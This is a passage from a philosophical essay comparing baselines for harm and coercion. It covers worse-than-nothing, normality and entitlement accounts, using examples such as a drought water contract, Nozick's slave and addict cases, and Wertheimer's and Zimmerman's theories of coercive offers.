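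Immerman's discussion of another case suggests a different reply. Suppose Batman gives Robin the clubs and then takes them back. Immerman says that taking back the clubs harmed Robin, but that the two acts together did not. We could likewise treat adopting and neglecting the dog as one episode. If the owner had done nothing from the start, a kinder family might have adopted the dog, so the whole episode harmed it. This reply doesn't work for parents who neglect their own child, because if they had done nothing from the start, the child would not have existed. It also lets us change the verdict by choosing where the episode begins, which is hardly better than choosing a new baseline for each case.

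This fix is harder to apply to a case from Warren Quinn, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. You are on a train, on your way to save some people from drowning, when you see someone tied to the tracks. You could stop the train, but you let it run on to reach the people drowning. Quinn thinks you kill the person on the tracks although you don't act. On the worse-than-nothing account, you don't even harm that person. Starting the episode earlier makes no difference if the train would have run without you.

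Extending the account to events also has an odd result, which Immerman's example of a heart that explodes instead of beating normally shows. If the heart had done nothing, it would have stopped and its owner would have died anyway, so he classes the explosion as a failure to help. But the extension was meant to cover harms that nobody causes, such as the falling branch, and a fatal heart failure seems at least as clear an example.

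### Older relatives

Immerman acknowledges that Jonathan Bennett, Shelly Kagan and Alan Donagan discussed similar comparisons before him. They mainly wanted to distinguish doing harm from allowing it, but their tests also involve imagining the agent without some feature and considering whether the victim would still have suffered. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of these tests, quotes Kagan's version, in which the question is "whether the victim would have been better off had the agent not existed". In Kagan's own counterexample, a king's younger son squanders his inheritance and starves when his elder brother, now king, refuses him food. Without the elder brother he would have inherited the throne, so under this test the refusal counts as doing harm. Immerman's comparison avoids this result, because the younger son would have been just as hungry if his brother had done nothing.

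On Bennett's first test, an agent merely allows a harm if it would have occurred even if the agent had temporarily lost the ability to act. On his second, the agent merely allows it if most of the ways the agent could have moved would have led to it. An example from Frances Howard-Snyder is a problem for both tests. An assassin called Sassan shoots Victor, while a second assassin waits to shoot him if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died if Sassan had been paralysed, and he would have died after most of the movements Sassan could have made. Both tests therefore imply that Sassan merely allowed the death, even though he shot Victor.

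Immerman faces the same problem in the case of a gangster who kills a politician, knowing that a rival will otherwise do it. He accepts that the killing doesn't harm the politician, and compares it with pushing a pedestrian out of the path of one car and accidentally into the path of another. The pedestrian would have died anyway, and the push seems neither to harm nor to benefit them. Immerman adds that where several people act, we can also ask whether their acts together did harm. That helps when two killers collaborate, but not in the gangster case, because the rival never acted. Johansson and Risberg also raised cases with a second attacker in their earlier reply, *Against the Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm* (2023). They now concede that Immerman's verdict on such a case is defensible, because the victim was already heading for the second attacker.

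*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* traces the trouble with the Sassan case to the assumption that people who do harm must make a difference to whether it occurs. This diagnosis is convincing about *doing*, since Sassan's bullet killed Victor no matter who else was waiting to kill him. But Immerman can agree that Sassan killed Victor and still deny that Victor was worse off overall.

Under Donagan's test, we imagine that the agent did not interfere with "the course of nature" and consider whether the result would have been the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it isn't clear what we should imagine, though perhaps the agent is asleep or in a trance. It gives the counterexample of a man who wakes to see a rock rolling towards him. He could move aside, but the rock would then kill some children further down the hill, so he stays where he is and it seriously injures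 him. Had he stayed asleep, his body would have stopped the rock anyway, so Donagan's test implies that he merely allowed it to stop. The worse-than-nothing account has a similar problem if we define benefit in the same way. The children would have been just as safe if he had slept on, so the account would imply that he did not benefit them by staying in the rock's path.

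## The normal course of events, in harm and in causation

The normality baseline compares what happened with the usual or expected course of events. Unlike Donagan's test, it includes whatever the agent usually does. In the drought, the owner's usual release would give the farmer 8 units, so getting 7 is a loss of 1. We can work this out without knowing what the owner would otherwise have done, or what it means to do nothing with a set of gates. But we need to know what "normal" means, and the word has at least three senses.

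### Three senses of "normal"

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, distinguish three senses of "normal" while building a mathematical model of causal judgments. "Normal" can mean statistically usual, like the average or the most common value. It can mean functioning properly, as hearts and car engines are supposed to. It can also mean conforming to a norm, such as a moral rule, a law or an employer's policy. What is normal in one sense may not be normal in another. For example, the philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that tadpoles are supposed to grow into frogs, although most are eaten before they do.

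Each sense gives the farmer a different baseline. The statistical one is 8 units. If the gates were designed to release 2.5 units in a drought but rust has jammed them, the baseline of proper functioning is 8.5. The contract is a norm, and it puts the baseline at 9. Because the owner owes this water to the farmer, the baseline of conformity to a norm is the same here as the entitlement baseline. The two can differ, since some rules impose duties that aren't owed to anyone in particular.

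Philosophers dispute whether "normal" is ambiguous between a statistical and a normative sense. Keller, in *A new 'normal'*, defends the usual view that it is, against Jon Bebb, who sees no reason to believe so. In either case, we easily move from the statistical sense to the normative one. Halpern and Hitchcock mention the schools that used to force left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if it were wrong to do what most people don't.

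We also have to choose a reference class, the group of cases that we compare this one with. The owner's usual release in a drought is 2 units, but if other owners along the river usually release 1, a release of 1 is low for this owner and normal for owners along the river. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip is worse off than normal only where diners usually tip. Proper functioning also depends on a reference class. The bioethicist John Harris wanted to define a harmed condition without relying on intuitions about what is normal, but *Harris, harmed states, and sexed bodies* argues that we sometimes have to refer to the normal capacities of a person's sex. For example, being unable to become pregnant might be a harmed condition for a young woman, but not for a man.

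### Blindness and the lack of genius

The normality baseline seems most useful for conditions that nobody caused. Kahane and Savulescu (2012), in *The Concept of Harm and the Significance of Normality*, begin by comparing two lists of conditions. Most people consider those on the first list serious harms: severe intellectual impairment, paraplegia, blindness and death in one's twenties. Nobody expects much sympathy for those on the second, which are having an IQ below 160, lacking great artistic talent and living less than 130 years. The counterfactual baseline treats the two lists alike, because someone with an IQ of 100 might have had a better life with an IQ of 160, just as a blind person might have had a better life with sight. It also implies that lacking X-ray vision harms us all.

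Kahane and Savulescu reject the natural explanation, that blind people lack something normal for human beings, because they think biological normality has no moral importance in itself. Evolution is undirected, so they consider any line based on our biology arbitrary, and statistical lines even more so. Intellectual disability is commonly defined as an IQ below 70, two standard deviations below the average, but the line could as easily have been set at 85, one standard deviation below. They find it astonishing that a murderer's life could depend on having an IQ of 69 rather than 72.

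They then consider several explanations that don't mention normality:

- Blindness might be positively bad, while an ordinary IQ merely deprives people of benefits. But blindness also does its damage by depriving people of things.
- The first list might consist of real dysfunctions. But a very low IQ can be part of ordinary genetic variation, and the processes that stop people from living past ninety are real enough.
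- Sight might have been a realistic possibility for the blind person, as genius was not for the rest of us. But some children inherit genes that make blindness certain. If probability were what mattered, failing to win the lottery would be a greater misfortune than being born blind.
- The conditions on the first list might make lives bad, rather than just less good. But a healthy, wealthy and cheerful blind person probably has a better life than many people who can see.

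On their own account, statistical normality matters because it is connected with other things that matter, including explanation. When we explain why someone's life is going less well than other people's, we take for granted what nearly everyone has or lacks, so it is informative to mention blindness but not a lack of telepathy. This depends on context. Colour blindness, for example, is usually a trivial disadvantage but could be a disaster for a great painter.

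Justice is another. We can't remove every obstacle to well-being, so we have to choose. If we should give priority to the worst off, or to people who lack opportunities that most others have, we will often have reason to cure blindness before raising average IQs, even if both would add the same amount of well-being. Kahane and Savulescu make a similar argument about sympathy and regret, which they also regard as limited resources.

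This explains the difference between the lists without giving the average any moral weight of its own, but it doesn't make normality the baseline for harm. The items on both lists are still obstacles to well-being, and Kahane and Savulescu say we have the same kind of reason to remove those on either list. Normality only affects which obstacles we mention, treat first and feel sorry about. This smaller role seems right, because a baseline of human normality misses some losses. In Rabenberg's example, a brain injury leaves a genius with average intelligence. The genius has lost a great deal but is not below normal.

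It also means that priorities change with the population. Kahane and Savulescu accept this, and say that in the Western world it is already a disadvantage not to have a computer or a mobile phone. It is harder to accept the consequence that if almost everyone were blind, equality of opportunity would give us no special reason to cure blindness first, even if each blind person still missed out on just as much.

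We can also prejudge what is good for unusual people if we use normality as the baseline. Reynolds, in *Toward a Critical Theory of Harm*, discusses people who intensely want a healthy limb amputated. Some argue that surgeons must refuse because of their duty not to harm patients. Reynolds objects that this argument's concept of harm relies on suspect notions of biological and statistical normality. Kahane and Savulescu could agree, because on their view the question is how the operation would affect the patient's well-being, and having a normal number of limbs doesn't settle that.

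### Causes and background conditions

Normality can also affect claims of harm when nobody uses it as the baseline. If harming people requires causing them a loss, harm depends on what counts as a cause, and many philosophers think this depends partly on what is normal. A fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, but we usually say only that the spark caused it. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained this by distinguishing causes, which are abnormal, from normal background conditions. *Causality and Rights* illustrates their view with a fire in a movie house, where oxygen is always present and so is only a background condition. But if oxygen leaks into a part of a laboratory that scientists normally keep free of it, the leak can be the cause of a fire.

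The distinction matters most for omissions. In an example from Bernstein's *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, a gardener fails to water your plants and they die. The Queen didn't water them either. The plants would have lived if either had watered them, yet most of us would say that the gardener's failure caused the plants to die and that the Queen's did not. If we go only by what would have happened otherwise, we have to treat the two failures alike. We then seem forced to say either that omissions are never causes or that there are far more causes than we ordinarily think.

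McGrath avoids this choice by appealing to what is normal, in the sense of what is supposed to happen. On her account, a failure to do something causes an event if doing it would have prevented the event and been a normal way to prevent it. The gardener, unlike the Queen, is supposed to water the plants. The standard doesn't have to be moral. An alarm clock is supposed to ring at the set time, so its failure to ring can cause someone to be late. A failure can also be a cause even if the person was never likely to act. If a habitual liar promises to water a plant and doesn't, this failure causes the plant's death, because people are supposed to keep promises.

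*Absence and Abnormality* argues that McGrath's account and a rival that also appeals to norms both fail in cases of double prevention, where one thing stops another from preventing an outcome. In many guns, for instance, pulling the trigger removes a catch that was holding back a spring. The absence of the catch helps cause the shot, but it is normal in a gun that works properly. This is a clear problem for the view that only abnormal absences are causes. McGrath might reply that a catch is supposed to prevent shots, but it is also supposed to move when someone pulls the trigger.

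Beebee (2004) has a more basic objection. She agrees that people use norms to pick out omissions, and even that Hart and Honoré's test describes too narrowly how they do it. In one of her examples, from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, a dog goes blind because its owner ignores an eye disease. We say that the owner's neglect caused the blindness even if this owner always neglects the dog and the neglect is therefore not unusual. A definition that fits ordinary speech has to count omissions that are abnormal *or* that violate a moral, legal or other norm.

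But Beebee thinks a definition of this kind describes how people talk, not what causes what. If two people disagree about whether a drug company should have foreseen a side effect, they will disagree about whether its failure to warn patients caused the patients' illness. It seems odd that a causal fact should depend on which of them has the right standards. Appealing to what is unusual works no better. Suppose Flora likes doing favours for her neighbours but always stops after about a month. She waters a neighbour's orchids for thirty days and then stops, and they die. Watering them was normal for her that month, but stopping is also normal for her, and Beebee sees no principled way to choose between the two.

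Beebee concludes that omissions are never causes, although they can explain things. "The orchids died because Flora failed to water them" is true, since it gives information about what would have kept them alive. "The orchids died because the Queen failed to water them" is equally true, but useless to someone who wants to know whom to blame. Beebee has to accept some odd results, such as that if someone throws Flora into empty space, the lack of air explains her death but doesn't cause it.

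Her distinction helps accounts of harm that require causation, because without it they couldn't count starving a child as a harm. We could say instead that people harm someone when that person is worse off *because* of what they did or failed to do. But both the gardener's failure and the Queen's satisfy this condition, so we would still need a norm to exclude the Queen.

Lawyers have a similar choice. They can say that omissions can be causes, or they can make failing to prevent a result a separate ground of responsibility for it. The legal theorist Andrew Simester holds that omissions can be causes. In *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, Stark (2025) thinks Simester needs to explain more fully why the law should say this instead of creating the separate ground.

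### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

Halpern and Hitchcock try to accommodate all sides of this dispute in one model. In their example, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot weather, a neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and the flowers die. Let *H* be 1 if the weather is hot and 0 if it is cool, let *W* be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers and 0 if not, and let *D* be 1 if they die and 0 if they live. Then

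*D* = *H* × (1 − *W*).

In fact the weather was hot (*H* = 1) and the neighbour did not water the flowers (*W* = 0), so they died (*D* = 1). To test whether something was a cause, we change its value and see whether the flowers survive, though in more complicated cases we may also have to fix the values of other variables. Cool weather would have saved the flowers, and so would watering, so the heat and the neighbour's failure to water both pass this test.

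Halpern and Hitchcock then rank possible worlds by how normal they are. A candidate counts as a cause only if the world in which we tested it is at least as normal as the actual world. If several candidates pass, the best cause is the one whose test world is most normal. Different views about omissions correspond to different rankings.

| View | How the worlds rank | The neighbour's failure is |
|---|---|---|
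| Omissions are never causes | Cool weather above the actual world, and the actual world above watering | Not a cause |
| Omissions have a secondary status | Cool weather above watering, and watering at least level with the actual world | A weaker cause than the heat |
| Omissions are always causes | Cool weather level with watering, or only slightly above it | As good a cause as the heat, or nearly |
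| It depends on norms | Watering at least level with the actual world only if there was an obligation or expectation to water | A cause only in that case |

We can deal with the gardener and the Queen in the same way. A world in which the gardener waters the plants is at least as normal as the actual one, while a world in which the Queen waters them is much less normal. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), which sets out an earlier version of the model, has a hospital case with the same structure. If no doctor treats a sick patient, the only doctor whose failure causes his sickness is the one whose job it was to treat him.

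The ranking also separates cases that have the same equations. Suppose lightning strikes a forest while an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. Both seem to be causes of the fire. Then suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The assassin's restraint or the antidote alone would have kept the victim alive, so the equations are the same, but most people deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival. To test the antidote, we imagine a world with poison and no antidote. Poisoning is less normal than what the assassin actually did, and leaving out the antidote is more normal than what the bodyguard did. Halpern and Hitchcock treat this world and the actual one as incomparable, so the antidote fails the test.

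Halpern and Hitchcock's model can represent many views because it doesn't specify which ranking of normality is correct. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) notes that the ranking is meant to cover both statistical and normative judgments. If a neighbour is supposed to water the flowers but never does, these judgments conflict, and the model doesn't determine whether watering is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock would leave that to argument, and they expect lawyers, for example, to defend the rankings they rely on.

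They also answer Beebee's worry about objectivity by saying that the equations describe what would happen if we changed something, and that norms don't affect them. We use norms only when we pick out particular causes, often to assign responsibility. Beebee could accept nearly all of this. Both sides believe in an objective structure that doesn't depend on norms, but they disagree about whether the word "cause" belongs to that structure or to our judgments about it.

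### What the experiments found

Halpern and Hitchcock describe a story about pens that Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser used to test the effect of norms. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

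Each participant rated one of two statements on a scale from −3 (completely disagree) to +3 (completely agree). The average rating was 2.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and −1.2 for the same statement about the assistant. The difference is hard to explain by how unusual the behaviour was, because professors and assistants both regularly took pens. The obvious explanation is that only the professor broke a rule.

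Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 with a scale from 1 to 7, and got average ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. The difference was statistically significant, but less than half as large as in the original experiment. The professor's rating was also close to the middle of the scale, so people on average neither agreed nor disagreed that he caused the problem. In a version where professors were allowed to take pens, his rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant behaved the same way. Halpern and Hitchcock reasonably conclude that causal judgments are partly comparative.

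It is less clear that the rule affects people's concept of causation. They might hear "caused the problem" as "is to blame for the problem", or think worse of the professor. Mark Alicke found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a bad outcome if they have a low opinion of that person. But Hitchcock and Knobe found a similar effect with norms of proper functioning, which is harder to attribute to blame. *Cause by Omission and Norm* reports further experimental evidence that people use norms to select causes from among omissions. It would be useful to test whether pointless rules have the same effect as sensible ones. If they do, the effect looks more like a bias.

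Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, investigated how people decide what is normal. They asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the number of hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third estimated the average amount, another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest said what a normal amount would be. For television, people put the average at four hours but the normal amount at about three. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal in 14 of the 20 cases, compared with about seven expected by chance.

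Bear and Knobe also used the average and the ideal to predict the normal amount, after converting all three to logarithms. The average was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.70 compared with 0.33 for the ideal. The average alone explained 93% of the variation, and adding the ideal raised this to 96%.

These results show that people's judgments of what is normal are not purely statistical, but they don't establish that each person mixes the average with the ideal. The figures are averages over groups of about thirty, so they would also fall between the two if some people took "normal" to mean average and others took it to mean ideal, as Keller's ambiguity would allow. Bear and Knobe conclude, partly from a further study in which people learned about an unfamiliar category, that people combine both kinds of information into a single notion. Knobe still holds this view. In a January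 2026 lecture, he applied it to causation, disease and whether traits are innate, according to the abstract in *Call*, a page of academic notices (Bauer 2026).

### When mistreatment is common

The main objection to a baseline of normality is that mistreatment stops counting as harm once it becomes common. If the owner releases 1 unit in this drought, the farmer gets less than normal. But if the owner does the same in every drought, 1 becomes the usual release, the statistical baseline drops to 7, and the farmer no longer has a loss relative to it.

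The same problem arises for causation. Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock whether people could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence, giving the example of a neighbour who agrees to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbour may be just as culpable, but that people would consider her less of a cause because they would hold the homeowner partly responsible for choosing her. Beebee, by contrast, thinks common sense rejects the idea that people's negligence has no effects if they are negligent enough.

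Bear and Knobe worry that something similar happens to our moral judgments. In *Caught in the normalisation trap* (Gulf News), they suggest that as Donald Trump keeps doing things people once considered outlandish, these things come to seem more normal and therefore less bad. Their mixed notion of normality would slow this down, since our ideals needn't change with the average, but it wouldn't stop it. If their figures also applied to changes over time, which the television study didn't test, doubling the average while the ideal stayed the same would raise the normal amount by about 60%.

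One reply is to widen the reference class. A child whose parents hit him every day is treated normally for his family, but not for children in general. The reply works only if such mistreatment is rare elsewhere. We would also probably choose the wider class because we already think the parents are doing something wrong.

A better reply, available on Kahane and Savulescu's view, is that mistreatment makes people's lives go worse however common it is. But this reply gives up normality as the baseline and returns to a comparison with how people would otherwise have fared. It also leaves some of the problem unsolved, because on their view the rarity of a disadvantage can still affect how urgently we should deal with it.

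Someone who wants to keep a baseline of normality can instead take "normal" to mean conforming to a norm. People are supposed to keep their promises, even if a liar habitually breaks his. McGrath, however, allows habits to set standards too, so by one standard the liar's failure is normal. This isn't a problem for her account of causation, which requires only that he fail to meet at least one standard, but for a baseline for harm we have to know which standard to measure from. We also can't just use the norms that a society accepts, because the laws and customs a slave lives under may permit his owner to beat him every day. To count those beatings as harms, we have to use norms that his society ought to have had.

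## Threats, offers and two meanings of what is expected

A slave whose owner beats him every day is also a central case in the theory of coercion, which faces the same choice of baseline. Robert Nozick introduced the case in "Coercion" (1969). Kiener, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Coercion*, considers Nozick's article the most important modern contribution to the subject. Nozick focuses on cases where one person threatens to bring about some consequence if another does a certain thing, and the other refrains, partly to avoid that consequence. Offers don't normally coerce, so Nozick has to distinguish them from threats. On his account, a threat, unlike an offer, is a proposal to make the recipient worse off than the baseline.

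### The same form of words

Threats and offers can both take the form "I will do this if and only if you do that." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell which it is, we usually look at what will happen if the recipient refuses. Let *w*(refuse) be the recipient's well-being in that case and *b* their well-being at the baseline. The proposal is a threat when

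*w*(refuse) < *b*,

and otherwise it is an offer. If the robber's victim refuses, the robber will hurt her. Normally she would keep both her money and her health, so he is threatening her. If a travel agent's customer refuses to pay, the customer gets no holiday, but people don't normally get holidays free, so the agent is making an offer. Some proposals promise a reward for agreeing and a penalty for refusing. Philosophers call these "throffers", and on this test they are threats.

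A threat can also be too trivial to coerce anyone. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, therefore adds a threshold *n*. A threat coerces only if

*u*(complying and escaping the consequence) − *u*(refusing and suffering it) ≥ *n*,

where *u* is the utility to the recipient. A demand for money on pain of death passes easily. A demand for money on pain of having one's shoelaces tied together fails, since nearly everyone would rather have the knot. If someone demands $199 and otherwise will throw ink on a $200 blazer, the difference is about a dollar, and Zimmerman isn't sure what to say. The threshold can't replace the baseline, because it compares complying with refusing, and the travel agent's customer may also much prefer one to the other.

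### The slave and the addict

Nozick describes the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Both "normal" and "expected" have a predictive sense and a moral one. We can expect a friend who is always late to be late again and still expect them, morally, to be on time. Nozick has two cases in which these senses lead to different verdicts.

In one case, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave does a certain task. The slave dislikes the task, but less than a beating. In the other case, a supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 says that this time the addict must also perform a disagreeable task. Zimmerman, who gives this version of the case, supposes that morality requires the supplier not to provide the drug at all.

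| | The slave | The addict |
|---|---|---|
| If the recipient refuses | A beating | No dose |
| Predicted course | A beating, so the proposal is an offer | A dose for $20, so the proposal is a threat |
| Morally required course | No beating, so the proposal is a threat | No dose, so the proposal is an offer |
| Course the recipient prefers | The morally required one | The predicted one |
| Nozick's verdict | Threat | Threat |

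Neither baseline makes both proposals threats, but Nozick thinks both are. When the two baselines diverge, he proposes using "the course of events that the recipient of the action prefers". The slave would prefer not to be beaten, and the addict would prefer to get the dose at the old price.

When the two baselines disagree about a proposal, this rule nearly always makes it a threat, even though it seems to let the recipient decide. Recipients prefer whichever course is better for them, and if refusing would leave them worse off than on one of the courses, it would also leave them worse off than on the better one.

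This rule counts too many things as threats. Suppose a shop has sold bread for 10 lira for a year and then raises the price well above inflation. Customers predicted that they could buy bread for 10 lira, and they prefer that course, so the rule implies that the shopkeeper is threatening them. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on Nozick, uses this example to argue that the addict's supplier, like the shopkeeper, has only made a worse offer. Nozick can say that few price rises are serious enough to coerce anyone, and he allows that the supplier makes an offer as well as a threat, but it's still odd to say that the shopkeeper threatens anybody.

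The rule can give the other verdict if the recipient has conflicting preferences. Suppose the addict is trying to quit and sincerely wishes that nobody would sell him drugs, but can't bear to go without today's dose. The supplier is making an offer if the addict's considered wish sets the baseline, but a threat if his craving does. Kiener reports that Daniel Lyons criticised Nozick for giving the recipient's subjective preference a central role, and the addict's case seems a good reason to agree with Lyons.

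### Preferences and rights

Michael Gorr gives preferences a larger role than Nozick does. If they matter when the predicted and moral courses diverge, he sees no reason why they should matter less when the courses coincide, so he uses them to set the baseline in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can want almost anything. Workers would like to be paid without working, and customers would like free electricity. If the baseline is what they want, an employer who says that shirkers will lose their jobs is making a coercive threat, and so is a power company that says it will cut off people who don't pay.

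To avoid this result, Gorr would have to restrict which preferences count. The obvious options are to count only preferences for what people can realistically expect, or only preferences for what they can fairly demand, and these bring back the two baselines. He can't use the second, because he denies in *Toward A Theory of Coercion* (1986) that coercion is an essentially normative concept.

Gorr discusses a case that shows how hard it is to explain coercion without appealing to duties. A customer pays $5,000 for a service to be provided later. The provider then refuses to perform it without another $5,000, and the customer reluctantly pays. The provider seems to have coerced the customer, although he only threatened to do nothing. Gorr explains this without mentioning what the provider owed. By making the agreement, the provider started a sequence of events that would leave the customer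 with neither the service nor the original $5,000. This explanation depends on the customer having paid in advance. If payment was due afterwards, the provider would be breaking the same promise, but a customer who refused the new terms would be back where they were before the agreement, unless they had turned down another provider in the meantime.

Alan Wertheimer's baseline of rights covers both. In his book *Coercion* (1987), a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate their rights. The threat coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Two cases that Garnett adapts from Wertheimer in *Coercion* (2018) support this account. A private pharmacist sells a patient urgently needed medicine for a fair price of $50. A public pharmacist, whose job is to dispense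 the same medicine free, demands a $50 bribe for it. Both patients have little choice but to pay, but only the second could justifiably demand the money back on the grounds of coercion. This seems to be because only the second patient had a right to the medicine for free. The patients' predictions don't explain the difference, because the second patient could still demand the money back if every public pharmacist in the country took bribes.

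On Wertheimer's test, the slave receives a threat and the addict receives an offer, because nobody has a right to buy illegal drugs at last week's price. I think this is the better verdict on the addict, at least if the supplier did nothing to make him dependent.

Lawful coercion is a harder case for the test. Garnett describes a habitual drink-driver who stops only because a new law threatens a fair penalty. The driver has no right to escape a fair penalty, so on a baseline of rights the law doesn't coerce him, though many people would say it does. Kiener mentions a similar objection about a police officer who justifiably orders someone to drop a gun or be shot.

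Garnett replies that there are two concepts of coercion. The first is a kind of wrong, for which a baseline of rights is roughly correct. The second is subjection to somebody else's will, which is bad for a person and can occur when nobody violates a right. On this view, the law can coerce the driver without wronging him, and whether the moral baseline is suitable depends on what we use it for. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout on Wertheimer, attributes a similar flexibility to him. If someone offers to rescue a drowning swimmer for $10,000, the proposal is an offer compared with drowning, but a threat compared with the free rescue that the swimmer may have been owed.

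Zimmerman has a different complaint. If employers coerce workers only when they violate rights, we have to settle whether capitalism is just before we can say whether it is coercive, and by then the answer no longer matters much. Socialists and defenders of capitalism have long argued about whether employers coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve. Both sides thought they were arguing about freedom, and that coercion would count against capitalism.

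### Taking away the proposer

Harry Frankfurt begins by comparing the proposal with what would have happened had the proposer not intervened at all, a comparison that relies on neither predictions nor rights. A second handout titled *Coercion* (2026), on Frankfurt, calls this the "subtraction baseline". It gives sensible results for the shopkeeper, without whom there would be no bread to buy at any price, and for the slave, who would escape the beating if his owner did not intervene. But like other comparisons with an agent's absence, it fails if somebody worse, here a crueller owner, would have taken the agent's place.

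The addict would get no dose if the supplier were absent, so the supplier's proposal counts as an offer under simple subtraction. Frankfurt adds that withholding a benefit can be a threat if the proposer has the recipient in his power. For this, the recipient must need the benefit to prevent a serious loss of welfare and be unable to get it readily elsewhere, and the proposer must demand something unfair or improper in return. All three conditions may hold for an addict with no other supplier, while the shopkeeper's customers can usually go to another shop.

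The word "unfair" reintroduces a moral judgment. Zimmerman objects that a proposal can be coercive even if the proposer takes no improper advantage of anyone, and borrows an example from Lyons. A donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor has no duty to give, and the demand may be just, but the threat still seems coercive. This is a good objection to making unfairness a condition of all coercion, but it is less damaging if unfairness matters only when the proposer withholds a benefit that the recipient had no reason to count on.

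Zimmerman keeps a morally neutral baseline and gives up the assumption that only threats coerce. The slave's owner makes a genuine offer, but it is coercive because the slave would strongly prefer a starting point in which he was free. Zimmerman also requires that the preferred starting point be feasible and that the proposer actively prevent the recipient from being in it, so that not every disappointing offer counts as coercive.

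Two factory owners on an island illustrate the second condition. The first kidnaps a worker from the mainland, leaves him on the beach, and plans to offer him a terrible job the next day. The second, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, finds the starving worker first and offers him an equally terrible job. Either job would be better than starving. For Zimmerman, the kidnapper's offer would be coercive because he took away the worker's better options on the mainland, whereas the second owner only exploits the worker's misfortune. An employer can also block a worker's better options without having brought him to the island. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he keeps the worker there by preventing anyone from building boats.

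The account depends on a morally neutral idea of prevention, which is hard to find. Suppose the second owner has the only boat on the island and keeps it padlocked. The worker could sail home if it weren't for the padlock, which is as much an obstacle as a ban on building boats. If we say the owner is merely declining to help, that seems to be because the boat is his, and then we are relying on rights again.

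An editor put a similar challenge to Zimmerman. In one case, someone steals a car that its owner needs to earn a living, and offers to return it in exchange for a disagreeable task. In the other, the person who needs the car had stolen it years before. Its rightful owner finds it, takes it back and makes the same offer. Both proposers remove the other person from a situation that he strongly prefers, so on Zimmerman's theory they should be equally coercive. Zimmerman is unsure about the second case and says that we may have to give up some intuitions to keep the theory. But it is hard to accept that the second proposal is coercive, since the rightful owner seems only to be setting terms for the use of his own car.

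The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute over coercive offers may be largely about words. We could say that the employer coerces the worker by keeping him on the island, and then exploits him with the offer. This description is clearer because it separates what the employer did to the worker's options from what he proposed afterwards.

### From coercion to harm

A threat is close to a conditional proposal to harm, so anyone who measures threats from one baseline and harms from another needs to explain why. The main objections to these baselines also apply to both theories of threats and theories of harm. The slave's daily beatings are a problem for a predictive baseline, and a moral baseline is circular for anyone who hopes to use the concept of a threat or of harm to work out what rights people have.

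Nozick's preference rule is much less useful for harm. Suppose the upstream landowner's contract requires releasing only 1 unit in a drought, but the owner usually releases 2. The farmer is then owed a total of 7 but can predict 8, and prefers 8. Under Nozick's rule, an owner who releases exactly what the contract requires harms the farmer by 1 unit, but only because the owner was generous in the past. Victims will always prefer the higher baseline, so we can't use their preferences to decide whether they are entitled to complain about falling below it.

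Coercion also depends on what the victim believes, while harm depends more on what actually happens. As Gorr notes, a robber can hold up a bank with a fake pistol. The teller hands over the money because refusing seems likely to be fatal, although the robber could not have carried out the threat. A person who gives in to coercion can also end up better off than predicted, as the slave does if he performs the task and escapes the beating.

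Finally, a theory of coercion may not need a baseline. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, argues that philosophers need one only because they concentrate on the person under pressure. If we look only at that person, a gunman and a bookseller who demands a huge sum for a rare first edition both attach an unwelcome consequence to refusal, and only a baseline distinguishes them. Anderson looks instead at the gunman's power to injure people and how he acquired it. A theory of harm can't avoid a baseline in the same way, because a falling branch has no power over anyone in this sense, and we can tell whether it harmed someone only by looking at how that person fares.

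## What the person was owed, and how failing to benefit becomes harming

Wertheimer measures threats against what the recipient had a right to. The entitlement baseline measures harm the same way, by comparing how people fare with how they would have fared if they had received what somebody owed them. In the drought, this means comparing the farmer's 7 units with the 9 the contract promised, regardless of what the owner would otherwise have done or how little upstream owners usually release.

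In a passage that Tahzib discusses, Raz accepts that we harm people when we leave them worse off than before, but adds that we also harm a person by acts and omissions that leave him "worse off after them than he should then be". If A has a duty to improve B's situation and does nothing, A harms B even though B's situation stays the same.

"Should" can mean several things here, so the baseline has several versions. As before, *w* stands for B's well-being.

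- The moral-minimum version, which Immerman examines and rejects, counts A's act as harming B when *w*(A does the moral minimum) > *w*(actual). People do the moral minimum when they meet all their obligations, to everyone, and go no further.
- The directed-duties version counts the act as a harm when *w*(A fulfils A's duties to B) > *w*(actual). A's duties to other people don't count.
- The prior-rights version counts it as a harm when *w*(A respects B's prior rights) > *w*(actual). Prior rights are those that B has before we decide who must help whom, such as rights over B's body and property. Pavel (2015), in *Negative Duties, the WTO and the Harm Argument*, recommends a baseline of rights violations.

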